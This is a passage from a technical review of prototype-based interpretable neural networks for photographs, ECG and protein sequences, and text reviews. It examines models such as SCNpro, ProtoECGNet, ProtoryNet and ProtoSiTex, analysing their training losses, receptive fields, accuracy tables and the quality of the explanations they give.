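They had noticed that deep layers lose the spatial layout that shallow layers preserve, so their last change was to add a training term that makes the two layouts agree. Measured agreement rose from 12.4% to 70.8%, but consistency rose by only 3.1 points, or 6.1 points with VGG19. The lost layout therefore seems to explain a small part of the inconsistency, although this change was made last, when there was less left to improve.

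*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) also points to training. It applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet on four collections of photographs. All three used a ResNet-50 encoder, so depth can't account for the differences between them.

One test slightly changed the brightness, contrast, colour, noise, compression and blur of each picture all at once. PIPNet's prototypes were the most stable in both position and strength. PIPNet is trained to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of each picture, which closely resembles this test. It was also the most accurate model on birds, at 74.0%, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues caution that their training setup differs from the original ones and probably lowered performance.

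ProtoPNet was more sensitive to these small changes when classifying ten kinds of animals than on the harder tasks of classifying bird species or car models, with the same number of encoder layers in every case. Schlinge and colleagues infer that ProtoPNet relies on simpler visual features when those are enough to get the label right.

They also counted how many prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest similarity score in a picture. For ProtoPNet on birds, the average was 1,348 out of 2,000, compared with 68 for PIPNet, so a short list of top matches omits far more for ProtoPNet.

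### From photographs to sequences

The compression result probably carries over best, because it requires only a hidden clue that predicts the label. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the heart attack recordings in a dataset, and its machines filter the signal slightly differently. A prototype model could match ECGs partly by the filter, and a cardiologist would see two plausible traces. Hoffmann and colleagues make a similar point about medical images, where people are less likely to notice a bad match than in pictures of birds.

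The results on receptive fields apply to convolutional sequence models because the same arithmetic determines which readings can affect a match. They are less relevant to ProSeNet because it doesn't mark a location for the match that could be wrong.

The noise results are harder to transfer to sequences. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by 8/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 12.2. The same change to all 187 readings of a heartbeat moves it only 0.43, so an attacker can alter the input much less overall. A ten-second recording from twelve leads, at 100 readings per second, lies in between at 3.4. This form of attack wouldn't work on text, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. An attacker would have to replace whole words, which a reader might notice.

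## Comparing short segments in ECG and protein data

If a model matches a quarter of a second of one heartbeat to a quarter of a second of another, a cardiologist still has to work out why, but only has to examine about 30 readings. Ni and colleagues built SCNpro, the convolutional model they compared with ProSeNet, to match short segments like this, using one layer of filters and no recurrence. ProtoECGNet, by Sethi and colleagues, also compares segments, but its encoder is much deeper, so its matches can depend on more of the signal than it highlights.

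### How SCNpro scores a heartbeat

A filter multiplies each reading in a short window by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. SCNpro has 50 filters of each width, so every window becomes a vector of 50 numbers, z(t), where t is the window's starting position. Because the window moves one reading at a time, a heartbeat of 187 readings has 158 windows of width 30 and 138 of width 50. Vectors from filters of different widths aren't comparable, so each width has its own prototypes.

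The model compares every window with every prototype of the same width and keeps the best score for each prototype:

sⱼ(t) = exp(−‖pⱼ − z(t)‖₂²), and sⱼ = max over t of sⱼ(t).

As in ProSeNet, each class's logit is a weighted sum of these scores, with no negative weights and no constant term. Unlike in ProSeNet, every prototype belongs to a class from the start. The heartbeat model has 20 prototypes per class, and each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. After training, projection moves each prototype to the nearest segment from a training sequence of its own class. But the class label describes the whole heartbeat, so a "premature" prototype could land on a stretch of a premature beat that looks normal.

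In one of the paper's examples, SCNpro correctly classifies a premature ventricular beat. The three most similar prototypes have similarity scores of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.84 and weights of 1.24, 2.93 and 2.71, so they add about 1.23, 2.67 and 2.28 to the logit. The least similar of the three contributes almost twice as much as the most similar.

Using a single layer also weakens the argument about compression. ProSeNet compresses 187 readings into 50 numbers, whereas SCNpro turns 30 readings into 50 numbers, so different segments can keep separate embeddings. If the filters were linear and varied enough, close embeddings would guarantee that the waveforms differ by no more than a limit a developer could calculate. But the nonlinear function can still erase differences, and nothing in training keeps that limit small.

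In SCNpro, the position t that gave the maximum shows where the best match occurred. The logit doesn't depend on t, so a wave that occurs too early counts as much as the same wave at the right time, unless the same window also covers a neighbouring wave.

### Fitting prototypes to the segments

SCNpro's training penalty comes from a statistical measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of points. Here, they are the segments z and the prototypes p:

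MMD² = mean κ(z, z′) − 2 · mean κ(z, p) + mean κ(p, p′),

where κ is the Gaussian similarity. The result is zero only when the two collections have the same distribution. Suppose half of all segments lie at 0 on a line, the other half lie at 3, and the model has two prototypes.

| Prototypes at | κ among segments | κ between segments and prototypes | κ among prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
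| 0 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

The measure penalises duplicates in the second row, and in the third row it also penalises prototypes that lie far from every segment.

Ni and colleagues drop the first of the MMD's three terms because it doesn't depend on the prototypes. They also relax the second, since one informative segment can be enough to classify a heartbeat. They require each training sequence to have at least one segment near a prototype of its class, and each prototype to have at least one such segment nearby. When written as squared distances, these requirements become ProSeNet's clustering and evidence terms, applied to segments. The third term becomes the diversity term. The derivation therefore gives the three penalties a common origin, which they lacked when earlier researchers introduced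 them.

After these changes, the penalty no longer measures how well the two distributions agree. If 90% of the segments were at 0 and 10% at 3, prototypes at 0 and 3 would fully satisfy both relaxed requirements, although MMD² would be 0.32. This may be an advantage for an explanation, because a rare pattern can get its own prototype. Dropping the first term is harder to justify, because that term depends on the encoder. The encoder trains at the same time as the prototypes and can reduce the distances by moving the segments instead.

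Ni and colleagues plotted the latent space for the PTB heartbeats with and without the penalty. Without it, some prototypes still ended up among the segments, because close matches also help classification, but many segments had no prototype nearby. Of the penalty's three parts, the evidence term matters most for accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy on MIT-BIH to 73.3%.

### Accuracy on heartbeats and proteins

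The most informative comparison is with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) that has the same filter widths but no prototypes.

| Model | MIT-BIH heartbeats | PTB heartbeats | UniProtKB proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNpro | 97.41% | 96.43% | 97.09% |
| CNN without prototypes | 97.50% | 96.94% | 97.91% |
| LSTM without prototypes | 97.55% | 95.26% | 96.37% |
| ProSeNet | 95.94% | 94.51% | 95.96% |

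The prototypes barely reduced accuracy on MIT-BIH, but on proteins they raised the error rate from 2.1% to 2.9%. SCNpro was 1.1 to 1.9 points more accurate than ProSeNet, but some of this advantage may come from the convolutional encoder, because the plain CNN also beat the plain LSTM on two of the three datasets.

All of these figures come from random splits of the data. MIT-BIH contains over 100,000 heartbeats from only 47 people, so a random split puts beats from the same person in both the training and the test data. A near-perfect similarity score may therefore be partly due to the two beats coming from the same person.

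The protein data have a similar problem. One prototype is a stretch of 30 amino acids from the MnmG family:

FDVIIIGGGHAGTEAAMAAARMGQQTLLLT

The closest protein in the test data contains the same 30 letters, so we learn little about the encoder from its similarity of 1.000. A segment from another test protein differs from the prototype in 4 of the 30 positions and has a similarity of 0.996. Two others each differ in 11 positions, but their similarities are 0.994 and 0.985, so similarity clearly depends on more than the number of mismatched letters. Many of the mismatches swap isoleucine for valine, which are chemically alike, so a biologist might also regard these segments as close.

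The biologist can check a segment this short against known patterns. The letters GGGHAG fit a well-known pattern in proteins that bind the helper molecule FAD, and MnmG is one of them. Ni and colleagues suggest only that the prototype may represent a relevant structure. ProSeNet's shortened protein prototypes averaged 131 letters, and a reader would have had to find such a pattern in them unaided.

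### An older relative: shapelets

Researchers were already searching time series for short, telling patterns before prototype networks existed. A shapelet, a term that Ye and Keogh introduced in 2009, is a short stretch of a series that helps to separate one class from another. The classifier slides the shapelet S along a new series and records the smallest distance:

d(S, x) = min over t of ‖S − x(t : t+w−1)‖₂,

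where x(t : t+w−1) is the window of w readings that starts at t. SCNpro does almost the same thing, because exp(−d²) is largest where d is smallest. The difference is that a shapelet's distance compares the readings themselves, while SCNpro compares the filters' outputs. A reader can therefore see exactly what a shapelet's distance counts. SCNpro's filters can learn to ignore a harmless difference, such as a shifted baseline, but a reader can't tell from the plot which differences they ignore.

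Ni and colleagues point out this resemblance. They object that older methods either need a large pool of candidate shapelets or only discover shapelets, but they don't compare SCNpro with any of those methods.

*ProtoTSNet* includes such a test for a different segment-based model, on 30 multichannel time-series datasets, and neither approach was better on all of them. On recordings of goose and duck calls, the prototype model was 68.8% accurate and the shapelet method 43.6%. On a four-class task of estimating alcohol concentration, the prototype model reached only 29.4%, compared with 75.7% for the shapelet method. The prototype model had the best average rank among the methods with built-in explanations, but runs that exceeded the computing resources received the lowest rank, which worsened the shapelet method's average. The shapelet method also passed its distances to a rotation forest,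 a large collection of decision trees that is itself hard to explain.

In the same experiments, the most accurate prototype was not always short. The developers chose its length for each collection by cross-validation, which tests each option on held-out parts of the training data. The best length was the entire series on 10 of the 30 collections and half the series on another 7. A developer who wants short explanations may have to set the length by hand and accept some loss of accuracy.

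A short prototype can also cover the wrong part of a series. In an artificial dataset, the patterns that defined the four classes occupied the first 40 of 100 time steps, and the rest was random. *ProtoTSNet* classified every test series correctly with prototypes 20 steps long, but some prototypes extended into the random part, one of them by a large share of its length. Overlapping part of the real pattern was enough to identify the class, so training did not move the prototype fully onto it.

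### Twelve leads and 71 diagnoses

SCNpro's heartbeats are already cut out and have one label each. A full PTB-XL recording may show several conditions, some of which affect the rhythm over many beats while others change the shape of a single wave. Sethi and colleagues had a cardiologist and an internist sort the 71 PTB-XL labels by the kind of evidence a doctor would look for, and gave each group its own branch of ProtoECGNet.

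| Branch | Labels | What a prototype covers | Prototypes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The whole recording | 5 |
| Local waveform | 52 | A short window, all leads | 18 |
| Whole recording | 3 | The whole recording, all leads | 7 |

There are 1,037 prototypes in total. The rhythm branch covers conditions such as atrial fibrillation, the local branch covers most types of heart attack, and the third branch includes electrolyte disturbances. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging (2026), calls prototypes "case-based" only if they correspond to a whole patient example, and "part-based" otherwise. By that definition, only the local branch is part-based.

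Each branch uses a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, and measures cosine similarity instead of distance:

S(z, p) = a · (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖),

where a is a scaling factor. The score depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. It can also be well above 1, and one of the paper's examples has a similarity of 9.09.

In the local branch, the encoder turns the recording into 32 time steps, and a prototype spans three of them. The model scores the prototype at each of the 30 possible positions and averages the five highest scores. A pattern therefore scores higher if it recurs from beat to beat, whereas SCNpro uses only the highest score, so one good match is enough.

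A final layer combines the scores from all three branches to predict the 71 labels. Its weights can be negative, unlike SCNpro's, so a prototype can count against a diagnosis. A penalty shrinks the weights between a prototype and the diagnoses it doesn't belong to.

### Diagnoses that occur together

Most prototype models push prototypes of different classes apart. This causes trouble when one ECG can have several labels, because two kinds of heart attack may share the same abnormal wave. Sethi and colleagues therefore add a contrastive term to the training loss. For each pair of prototypes, they calculate how often the corresponding labels occur together:

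C = (recordings with both labels) / (recordings with at least one of them).

If 100 recordings have one label, 80 have the other and 60 have both, C is 60/120, or 0.5. The contrastive term is

L = −(1/√P) × (average S weighted by C − average S weighted by 1 − C),

where P is the number of prototypes and S is the similarity between two prototypes. Minimising L draws prototypes of related diagnoses together and moves those of unrelated diagnoses apart.

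As a result, two prototypes may be close because their waveforms are alike or because their diagnoses often occur in the same patients. The term uses only the labels, so a doctor can't tell from the match score which reason applies. The co-occurrence rates also come from a single dataset and may differ at another hospital.

The paper reports AUROC averaged equally over the labels.

| Labels and model | No prototypes | Prototypes, no contrastive term | Prototypes, contrastive term |
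|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rhythm labels | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| 52 local labels | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 3 whole-recording labels | 0.865 | 0.836 | 0.867 |
| All 71, rhythm-type model | 0.925 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| All 71, local model | – | 0.887 | 0.909 |
| All 71, whole-recording model | 0.899 | 0.868 | 0.907 |
| All 71, three branches combined | – | 0.886 | 0.913 |

The contrastive term improved every prototype model and raised the combined model's AUROC by 0.028. Dividing the work among three branches added much less. The combined model scored only 0.004 higher than the local model alone, and without the contrastive term it was no better than the local model.

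But the benefit of the contrastive term may be overstated. Sethi and colleagues ran a 1,000-trial search to set the strength of all four prototype penalties for the models with this term. The models without it used settings from an earlier study of brain recordings. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better settings for the other three penalties.

Sethi and colleagues state in a poster that the final model "matches the best black box benchmark". In the table, the best model without prototypes scores 0.012 higher. The claim fits better with a second measure, which gives common labels more weight. On that measure, the two models scored 0.907 and 0.908, with overlapping confidence intervals. The 0.012 gap is also uncertain, because the average in the table weights all labels equally and is therefore sensitive to rare diagnoses, a few of which have only one positive example in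 the test data.

Prototypes reduced performance the most on the rhythm labels, where AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.906. On the local labels, the prototype model did better than its counterpart without prototypes. A doctor would look for the conditions these local labels describe in short stretches of the trace, so short prototypes may suit them particularly well.

### How local is a local prototype?

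Sethi and colleagues explain a local match by highlighting what they call the exact 0.94-second window. They get this length by dividing the ten-second recording into 32 equal parts and taking three of them. But each of the encoder's 32 outputs depends on a stretch of signal much longer than one of these parts, and neighbouring stretches overlap heavily.

The length of that stretch follows from the standard ResNet-18 layout, where each filter of width w adds w − 1 times the spacing between the units below it.

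| Stage | Readings that can affect one unit | Spacing between units |
|---|---|---|
| First filter, 7 readings wide | 7 | 2 |
| Pooling, 3 units wide | 11 | 4 |
| First group of four layers | 43 | 4 |
| Second group | 99 | 8 |
| Third group | 211 | 16 |
| Fourth group | 435 | 32 |

Three neighbouring units can therefore depend on 435 + 2 × 32 = 499 readings. At 100 readings per second, this is about five seconds, or half the recording. Sethi and colleagues don't report a receptive field, so this figure is calculated from the standard layout, not measured on their trained network. Their description fits that layout. They changed the height of the first filter to cover all twelve leads but kept its width at 7, and they loaded pretrained weights into the remaining layers. Halving 1,000 readings five times, rounding up, also gives the 32 steps they report.

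In the paper's heart attack example, the highlighted window runs from 5.0 to 5.9 seconds. By this calculation, readings from about 3 to 8 seconds could have affected the match. At 60 beats per minute, that covers about five heartbeats, enough for the local branch to pick up information about rhythm.

The readings near the edges probably have little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. If the network were linear, with equal weights and no shortcuts between layers, roughly 95% of the influence on the three units would come from the central 2.4 seconds. The shortcuts in a real ResNet would probably narrow this span, while training could narrow or widen it. The highlighted window may well contain the most important part of the signal, but readings outside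 it could also have mattered.

Averaging adds a separate problem because the score comes from the five best positions, while the figure highlights only one. Five adjacent positions span seven of the 32 steps, or about 2.2 seconds even by the paper's own way of counting, and positions that are far apart can come from five different parts of the recording. A doctor who sees only the highlighted window misses the other four, which together contribute up to 80% of the average when the five scores are similar.

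A developer could measure the effect by changing the signal outside the highlighted window and recording how far the similarity score falls, as Sacha and colleagues did with photographs. The ProtoECGNet paper doesn't include such a test.

### What strict windows cost

Song and colleagues removed both problems in ProtoSSL. They encode each one-second window separately and take each prototype's score from the single best window. They also scale each lead with statistics from the whole training set, so the rest of the recording can't influence a window through the scaling either. Within the window, a deep encoder can still mix all 100 readings from all twelve leads, so a doctor can see which second matched the prototype but not which features in it produced the match.

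A model with strict windows, trained only on PTB-XL labels, reached an AUROC of 0.900 on PTB-XL, while ProtoECGNet's local model reached 0.909 on the same 71 labels. Strict windows may therefore lower AUROC by about 0.01, although the two models differ in other ways, including the number of prototypes. A network without prototypes reached 0.922 in Song and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining on a large collection of unlabelled ECGs and fine-tuning on PTB-XL raised the strict model's AUROC to 0.911, close to the 0.913 of ProtoECGNet's three branches combined.

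Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With 273 labelled recordings, the pretrained model reached 0.768, compared with 0.618 for the prototype model trained on labels alone and 0.715 for the network without prototypes.

Song and colleagues also tested how the prototypes affected performance by comparing their frozen model with one that had the same encoder and pretraining but no prototype layer. With 14 prototypes per label, the prototype model scored lower on four of six ECG datasets. On the structural heart disease data, for example, it scored 0.810, compared with 0.824 for the model without prototypes. Using 83 prototypes per label closed that gap, but with 12 labels, this means 996 prototypes, far more than a cardiologist could be expected to review.

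Some evidence suggests that the learned segments capture more than the quirks of one dataset, such as those caused by a hospital's equipment. Song and colleagues assigned the pretrained prototypes to diagnoses separately in three ECG collections, and the same prototypes were assigned to the same diagnosis far more often than expected by chance.

### Other recordings, other uses

Not all recent work on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity in the brain, compares short segments. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) describes a model that detects brief abnormal discharges associated with epilepsy. The model compares the embedding of a new EEG sample with that of every training sample and shows the closest matches, so it does not need learned prototypes or projection. It also displays each channel's weight on a map of the scalp, so a doctor can see which electrodes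 counted most, whereas SCNpro shows which moments did.

Many other EEG models use prototypes for a different purpose. *Learning Dynamic Neural Evidence Representations for Time-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists uses such as transferring a classifier from one person to another and making it more robust to differences between recordings. A prototype can serve as a stable reference point for these tasks without resembling anything a doctor would recognise.

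## Matching text sentence by sentence

ProtoryNet, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares individual sentences, rather than whole reviews, with its prototypes and keeps the matches in their original order. A review is already divided into sentences that most readers can understand individually, whereas the designers of segment-based ECG models had to choose a window width because a heartbeat has no natural breaks. In the journal version, *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories* (2023), Hong, Wang and Baek justify using sentences by citing linguistics, where some scholars treat the sentence as the smallest unit of language that performs a complete function.

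### From sentences to a trajectory

ProtoryNet classifies a review in five steps:

1. Split the review at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark.
2. Encode each sentence separately with a pretrained transformer, which outputs 512 numbers.
3. Compute the sentence's similarity to every prototype as exp(−d/10), where d is the distance between the two vectors.
4. Keep the highest similarity for each sentence and set the others to zero.
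5. Feed the results into an LSTM, one sentence at a time, and turn its output into a class score.

Hong and colleagues call the prototype that remains after step 4 the sentence's active prototype. The review's series of active prototypes, its "prototype trajectory", serves as the explanation. With 200 prototypes, a four-sentence review has 800 similarities, and step 4 reduces them to four. Hong and colleagues estimate that this step lowers accuracy by about 1%. Across their six collections of reviews, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

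ProtoryNet's encoder processes one sentence at a time, so the rest of the review can't affect a sentence's match. Unlike ProSeNet, it ties each match to a sentence that a person can read by itself.

### Making "nearest only" trainable

Step 4 is awkward to train because choosing a winner works like a switch. A small change to a prototype usually makes no difference to which one wins, and then at some point it suddenly does. Hong and colleagues replace the switch with a softmax:

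S = softmax(γ · s) × s,

where s holds one sentence's similarities to all the prototypes, the multiplication is entry by entry, and γ is a very large constant. Suppose a sentence has similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.60 to three prototypes. The softmax gives them these weights:

| Similarity | γ = 1 | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
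| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hong and colleagues use a γ of at least a million, so the LSTM receives 0.90, 0 and 0. The formula is smooth, but with such a large γ it is almost as abrupt as the switch. Unless a losing prototype's score is within about 0.00001 of the winner's, its weight is practically zero, and the classification error produces practically no gradient to move it.

The training loss adds two terms to the classification error:

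Loss = L_acc + α L_div + β L_proto.

The prototypicality term, L_proto, is the average distance from a training sentence to its nearest prototype. ProSeNet's clustering term plays the same role for whole reviews. Hong and colleagues saw prototypes drift away from the sentences when they left L_proto out.

The diversity term depends on d_min, the distance between the two closest prototypes:

L_div = σ(δ − d_min),

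where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and δ is the desired minimum distance, set to 1. According to the paper, the penalty disappears once the prototypes are further apart than δ. But the formula gives 0.73 for two identical prototypes, 0.50 at a distance of 1 and still 0.27 at a distance of 2, so it keeps pushing well past the threshold. It also acts on only one pair at a time.

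On hotel reviews, Hong and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and β from 0 to 0.01, and accuracy stayed high throughout. They didn't measure how either term affects the explanations, although the terms are there mainly to improve them.

ProtoryNet has no counterpart to ProSeNet's evidence term and relies on projection every ten epochs instead.

### Most of the prototypes are idle

When Hong and colleagues trained ProtoryNet on Amazon reviews with 200 prototypes, 92 of them were never active on the validation data. A single prototype was active for more than 40% of the sentences.

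They therefore prune the model after training. They count how often each prototype is active, delete the rarely active ones, freeze the encoder and the remaining prototypes, and retrain the LSTM and the final layers. On the Amazon reviews, deleting every prototype that was active for less than 0.5% of sentences left 14, and accuracy stayed at 91.8%. The other collections needed between 7 (hotels) and 23 (Rotten Tomatoes) prototypes to match the accuracy of all 200. On Amazon, starting with 100 or 400 prototypes gave a similar result.

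Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity term pushes surplus prototypes away from the sentences. The other terms may contribute too. A prototype that is never the nearest one gets almost no signal from the classification error and none from the prototypicality term, so there is little to move it back once it is far from the sentences.

A person can read 15 sentences in a minute. Ni and colleagues' rerun of Ming and Qu's ProSeNet has 150 or 200 prototypes, each a whole review, which would take much longer to read. However, having only 15 prototypes must make the matches coarse. Of the 15 that remain for Yelp, five are strongly positive, eight are strongly negative, and only two lie in between, so a lukewarm sentence has few suitable matches.

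The small number of prototypes also depends on training the encoder. Hong and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can move sentences towards the prototypes they match, so a few are enough to cover the space. A sentence may then be close to its prototype because training moved it there rather than because a reader would find the two alike.

### One review from first sentence to last

One of the paper's Yelp examples is a four-sentence review in which the customer's tone changes after the first sentence:

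| Sentence | Active prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| "I used to LOVE this place" | 1: "I love this place" | 0.972 |
| "But the service was TERRIBLE" | 15: "Food was terrible" | 0.011 |
| "The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food" | 10: "They finally brought my food out and left it …" | 0.027 |
| "I won't be coming back" | 14: "I won't be going back" | 0.011 |

ProtoryNet correctly predicts "negative". The plotted scores start near the top, fall to the bottom at the second sentence and stay there, which matches the review fairly well.

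Hong and colleagues obtain the scores by feeding each prototype into the trained model as if it were a one-sentence review. The model doesn't use them to make its predictions. For an actual review, the LSTM receives 15 numbers per sentence, 14 of them practically zero. The position of the remaining number identifies the prototype, and its size is the sentence's similarity to that prototype.

Two of the matches are also inexact. "I used to LOVE this place" implies that the customer no longer does, but its prototype is plain praise. The second match makes the same judgement, but about food instead of service. Neither mismatch matters for the prediction here, since three of the four matches are negative. But a restaurant owner who used the trajectory to find out what went wrong might blame the kitchen when the complaint was about service.

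### How accurate it is

Hong and colleagues compared ProtoryNet with ProSeNet and with DistilBERT, a compact transformer without prototypes. They trained two versions of ProtoryNet, one in which the sentence encoder was trained with the rest of the model and one in which it was kept fixed. None of the figures reported here involve pruning.

| Reviews | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, trained encoder | ProtoryNet, fixed encoder | ProSeNet |
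|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| Steam games | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% |

With a trained encoder, ProtoryNet was on average 1.9 points less accurate than DistilBERT, but more accurate than ProSeNet in every comparison. On two four-class tasks, its accuracy was 99.1% against ProSeNet's 98.4% for encyclopedia entries, and 92.7% against 87.8% for consumer complaints.

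Much of this lead may come from the encoder. ProtoryNet's encoder has more than 256 million parameters and was pretrained on other text, while ProSeNet used a two-layer LSTM. With the encoder fixed, ProtoryNet's lead shrank to between 0.8 and 4.2 points on five collections, and on Rotten Tomatoes, where most reviews are short, ProtoryNet fell 9.8 points behind. Hong and colleagues didn't give ProSeNet the same pretrained encoder, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy comes from matching sentences.

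### The recurrence now follows the comparison

ProSeNet runs its LSTM before the comparison with prototypes and ends with a weighted sum, so each prototype's contribution can be calculated exactly. ProtoryNet runs its LSTM after the comparison. A reader can therefore see the short series of readable sentences that enters the LSTM, but not how much each sentence contributed to the answer.

Could something simpler replace the LSTM? Hong and colleagues tried three substitutes, which received the sentiment scores of the active prototypes.

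| Reviews | Average score | Logistic regression | Decision tree | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 80.2% | 82.5% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Hotels | 89.6% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| IMDB films | 60.2% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Steam games | 77.1% | 81.5% | 79.0% | 92.4% |

They conclude that a sentiment's position in the review matters as well as its strength. That is plausible, but the substitutes were limited in other ways. Their inputs left out which prototype had produced a score and how similar it was. The logistic regression and the decision tree did receive the position of each score, but only for the first ten sentences. Shuffling the sentences and running the LSTM again would test the conclusion more directly, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

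Hong and colleagues keep the LSTM and explain it after the fact, using the method from *AdaAX* (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022). The method merges the LSTM's hidden states into a small diagram whose arrows are labelled with prototype numbers, so a reader can follow a path such as "prototype 11, then prototype 1". On Yelp, one such diagram was right for 91.4% of reviews.

The diagram can help find errors. One customer calls a shrimp dish under-seasoned and then praises the service and atmosphere. ProtoryNet matches the first sentence to a complaint about overcooked burgers (prototype 11) and the second to "I love this place" (prototype 1). The path from 11 to 1 leads to "positive", but the true label is negative. A reader can see that the matches are reasonable and that the error comes from how the LSTM combines them.

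The diagram simplifies a great deal. Hong and colleagues write that two reviews count as positive because they start with prototype 3 or prototype 1. By that rule, the review that begins "I used to LOVE this place" would be positive too. That review also fits a separate diagram for negative reviews, so a reader would have to know whether it was positive or negative before choosing a diagram.

### What the encoder still hides

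The old problem remains within each sentence. Another Yelp review in the paper praises a restaurant throughout, and its third sentence is "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it." ProtoryNet matches this sentence to prototype 9, whose writer would rather spend "that kind of money" somewhere with good service. Prototype 9 has a sentiment score of 0.028, among the lowest on the list.

Both sentences are about high prices, which may be why the encoder puts them together, but their conclusions are opposite. The customer was defending the price, yet Hong and colleagues present the dip in the trajectory as a strength because, on their reading, the restaurant can learn from it of a complaint about price. The model still predicts "positive", presumably because the LSTM gives more weight to the other three sentences, which all match positive prototypes.

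In the journal version, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users may not understand why two sentences count as similar, because the similarity score comes entirely from the embeddings. They hope that better language models will reduce bad matches and perhaps explain the good ones. But a better encoder could reduce bad matches without making it any easier to see why two sentences were matched.

Encoding sentences separately is also a problem because some of them need their context. In an example that Hong and colleagues wrote up for a user survey, a customer warns others away from a garage, describes new problems with the car after an $800 bill, and ends with "Unbelievable!" The first two sentences match prototypes with scores of 0.005 and 0.198. "Unbelievable!" matches the prototype "but eh" with a score of 0.683, and the model predicts "positive". The word can express praise or outrage,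 and a reader needs the previous sentence to tell which is meant.

### Several labels in one sentence

A sentence can also be too large a unit. "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" makes two points about a hotel, and ProtoryNet would have to match both to one prototype. Several later models use smaller pieces of text, including *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025). *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) splits sentences at commas and semicolons and allows a review to have several labels.

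The main dataset contains 3,002 hotel reviews with eight possible labels, such as food, location and value for money. Human annotators marked the exact phrase that justified each label. The encoder is RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained transformer that continues to train with the rest of the model.

Each epoch alternates between a clustering phase, which trains the prototypes for ten rounds with the classifier fixed, and a classification phase, which trains the classifier for 100 rounds with the prototypes fixed. Although Nareti and colleagues describe the clustering phase as unsupervised, its loss includes the classification loss, so labels can influence the prototypes unless the developer sets that term's weight to zero.

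The clustering loss pulls each phrase towards its nearest prototype, each prototype towards at least one phrase, and different prototypes apart. Nareti and colleagues also include what they call a sparsity term, which should limit how many phrases influence each prototype:

−(1/q) Σⱼ log(total share of phrases that prototype j receives),

where q is the number of prototypes. The formula does something else. With four phrases and two prototypes, it gives −0.69 if each prototype receives two phrases' worth, and 0.47 if the split is 3.9 to 0.1. Minimising it spreads the phrases evenly, which should prevent the idle prototypes that ProtoryNet has to prune.

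The classification loss compares predictions with labels at three levels:

L = λ₁ L_prototype + λ₂ L_sentence + λ₃ L_document.

The correct labels for a prototype are the labels of the phrases nearest to it, and the correct labels for a sentence are the labels of the phrases it contains. The document's labels come with the dataset. If the phrases are unlabelled, the developer can set λ₁ and λ₂ to zero or use a language model to predict the missing labels.

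To make a prediction, the model assigns each phrase to its nearest prototype and adds up those prototypes' label scores, first within each sentence and then over the whole document. It caps each total at 1. If the phrase about the view is assigned to a prototype that scores 0.8 for location, and the phrase about the staff is assigned to one that scores 0.7 for service, the sentence can receive both labels.

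A sum doesn't depend on order, so this step misses a shift from praise to blame, which ProtoryNet's LSTM can detect. Order matters little for finding the topics of a hotel review but could matter more for judging its overall sentiment. Weak evidence can also add up to too much, since three phrases that each score 0.4 for a label total 1.2, which already exceeds the maximum. Nareti and colleagues show a film review in which every phrase has a sensible prototype but the final prediction is still wrong, and they attribute the error to the summing.

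| Model | Hotel labels, F1 | Hotel labels, balanced accuracy | IMDB films, accuracy | Emotions in tweets, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSiTex | 87.2 | 83.7% | 96.6% | 84.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large, no prototypes | 87.2 | 84.6% | 96.3% | 83.2% |
| ProtoryNet | 62.6 | 50.0% | 88.2% | 72.9% |
| ProSeNet | 74.3 | 50.0% | 86.7% | 73.2% |

ProtoSiTex is almost as accurate with prototypes as its own encoder is without them. Its lead over the older prototype models is harder to interpret. A program that gave every review the same answer would get a balanced accuracy of 50%, so ProtoryNet and ProSeNet probably never learned the hotel task in this set-up. ProtoryNet's 88.2% on IMDB is also below the 91.4% that Hong and colleagues reported with a trained encoder.

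The results depend heavily on the encoder. When Nareti and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-Large with other pretrained models, F1 on the hotel labels fell to between 76.8 and 84.5.

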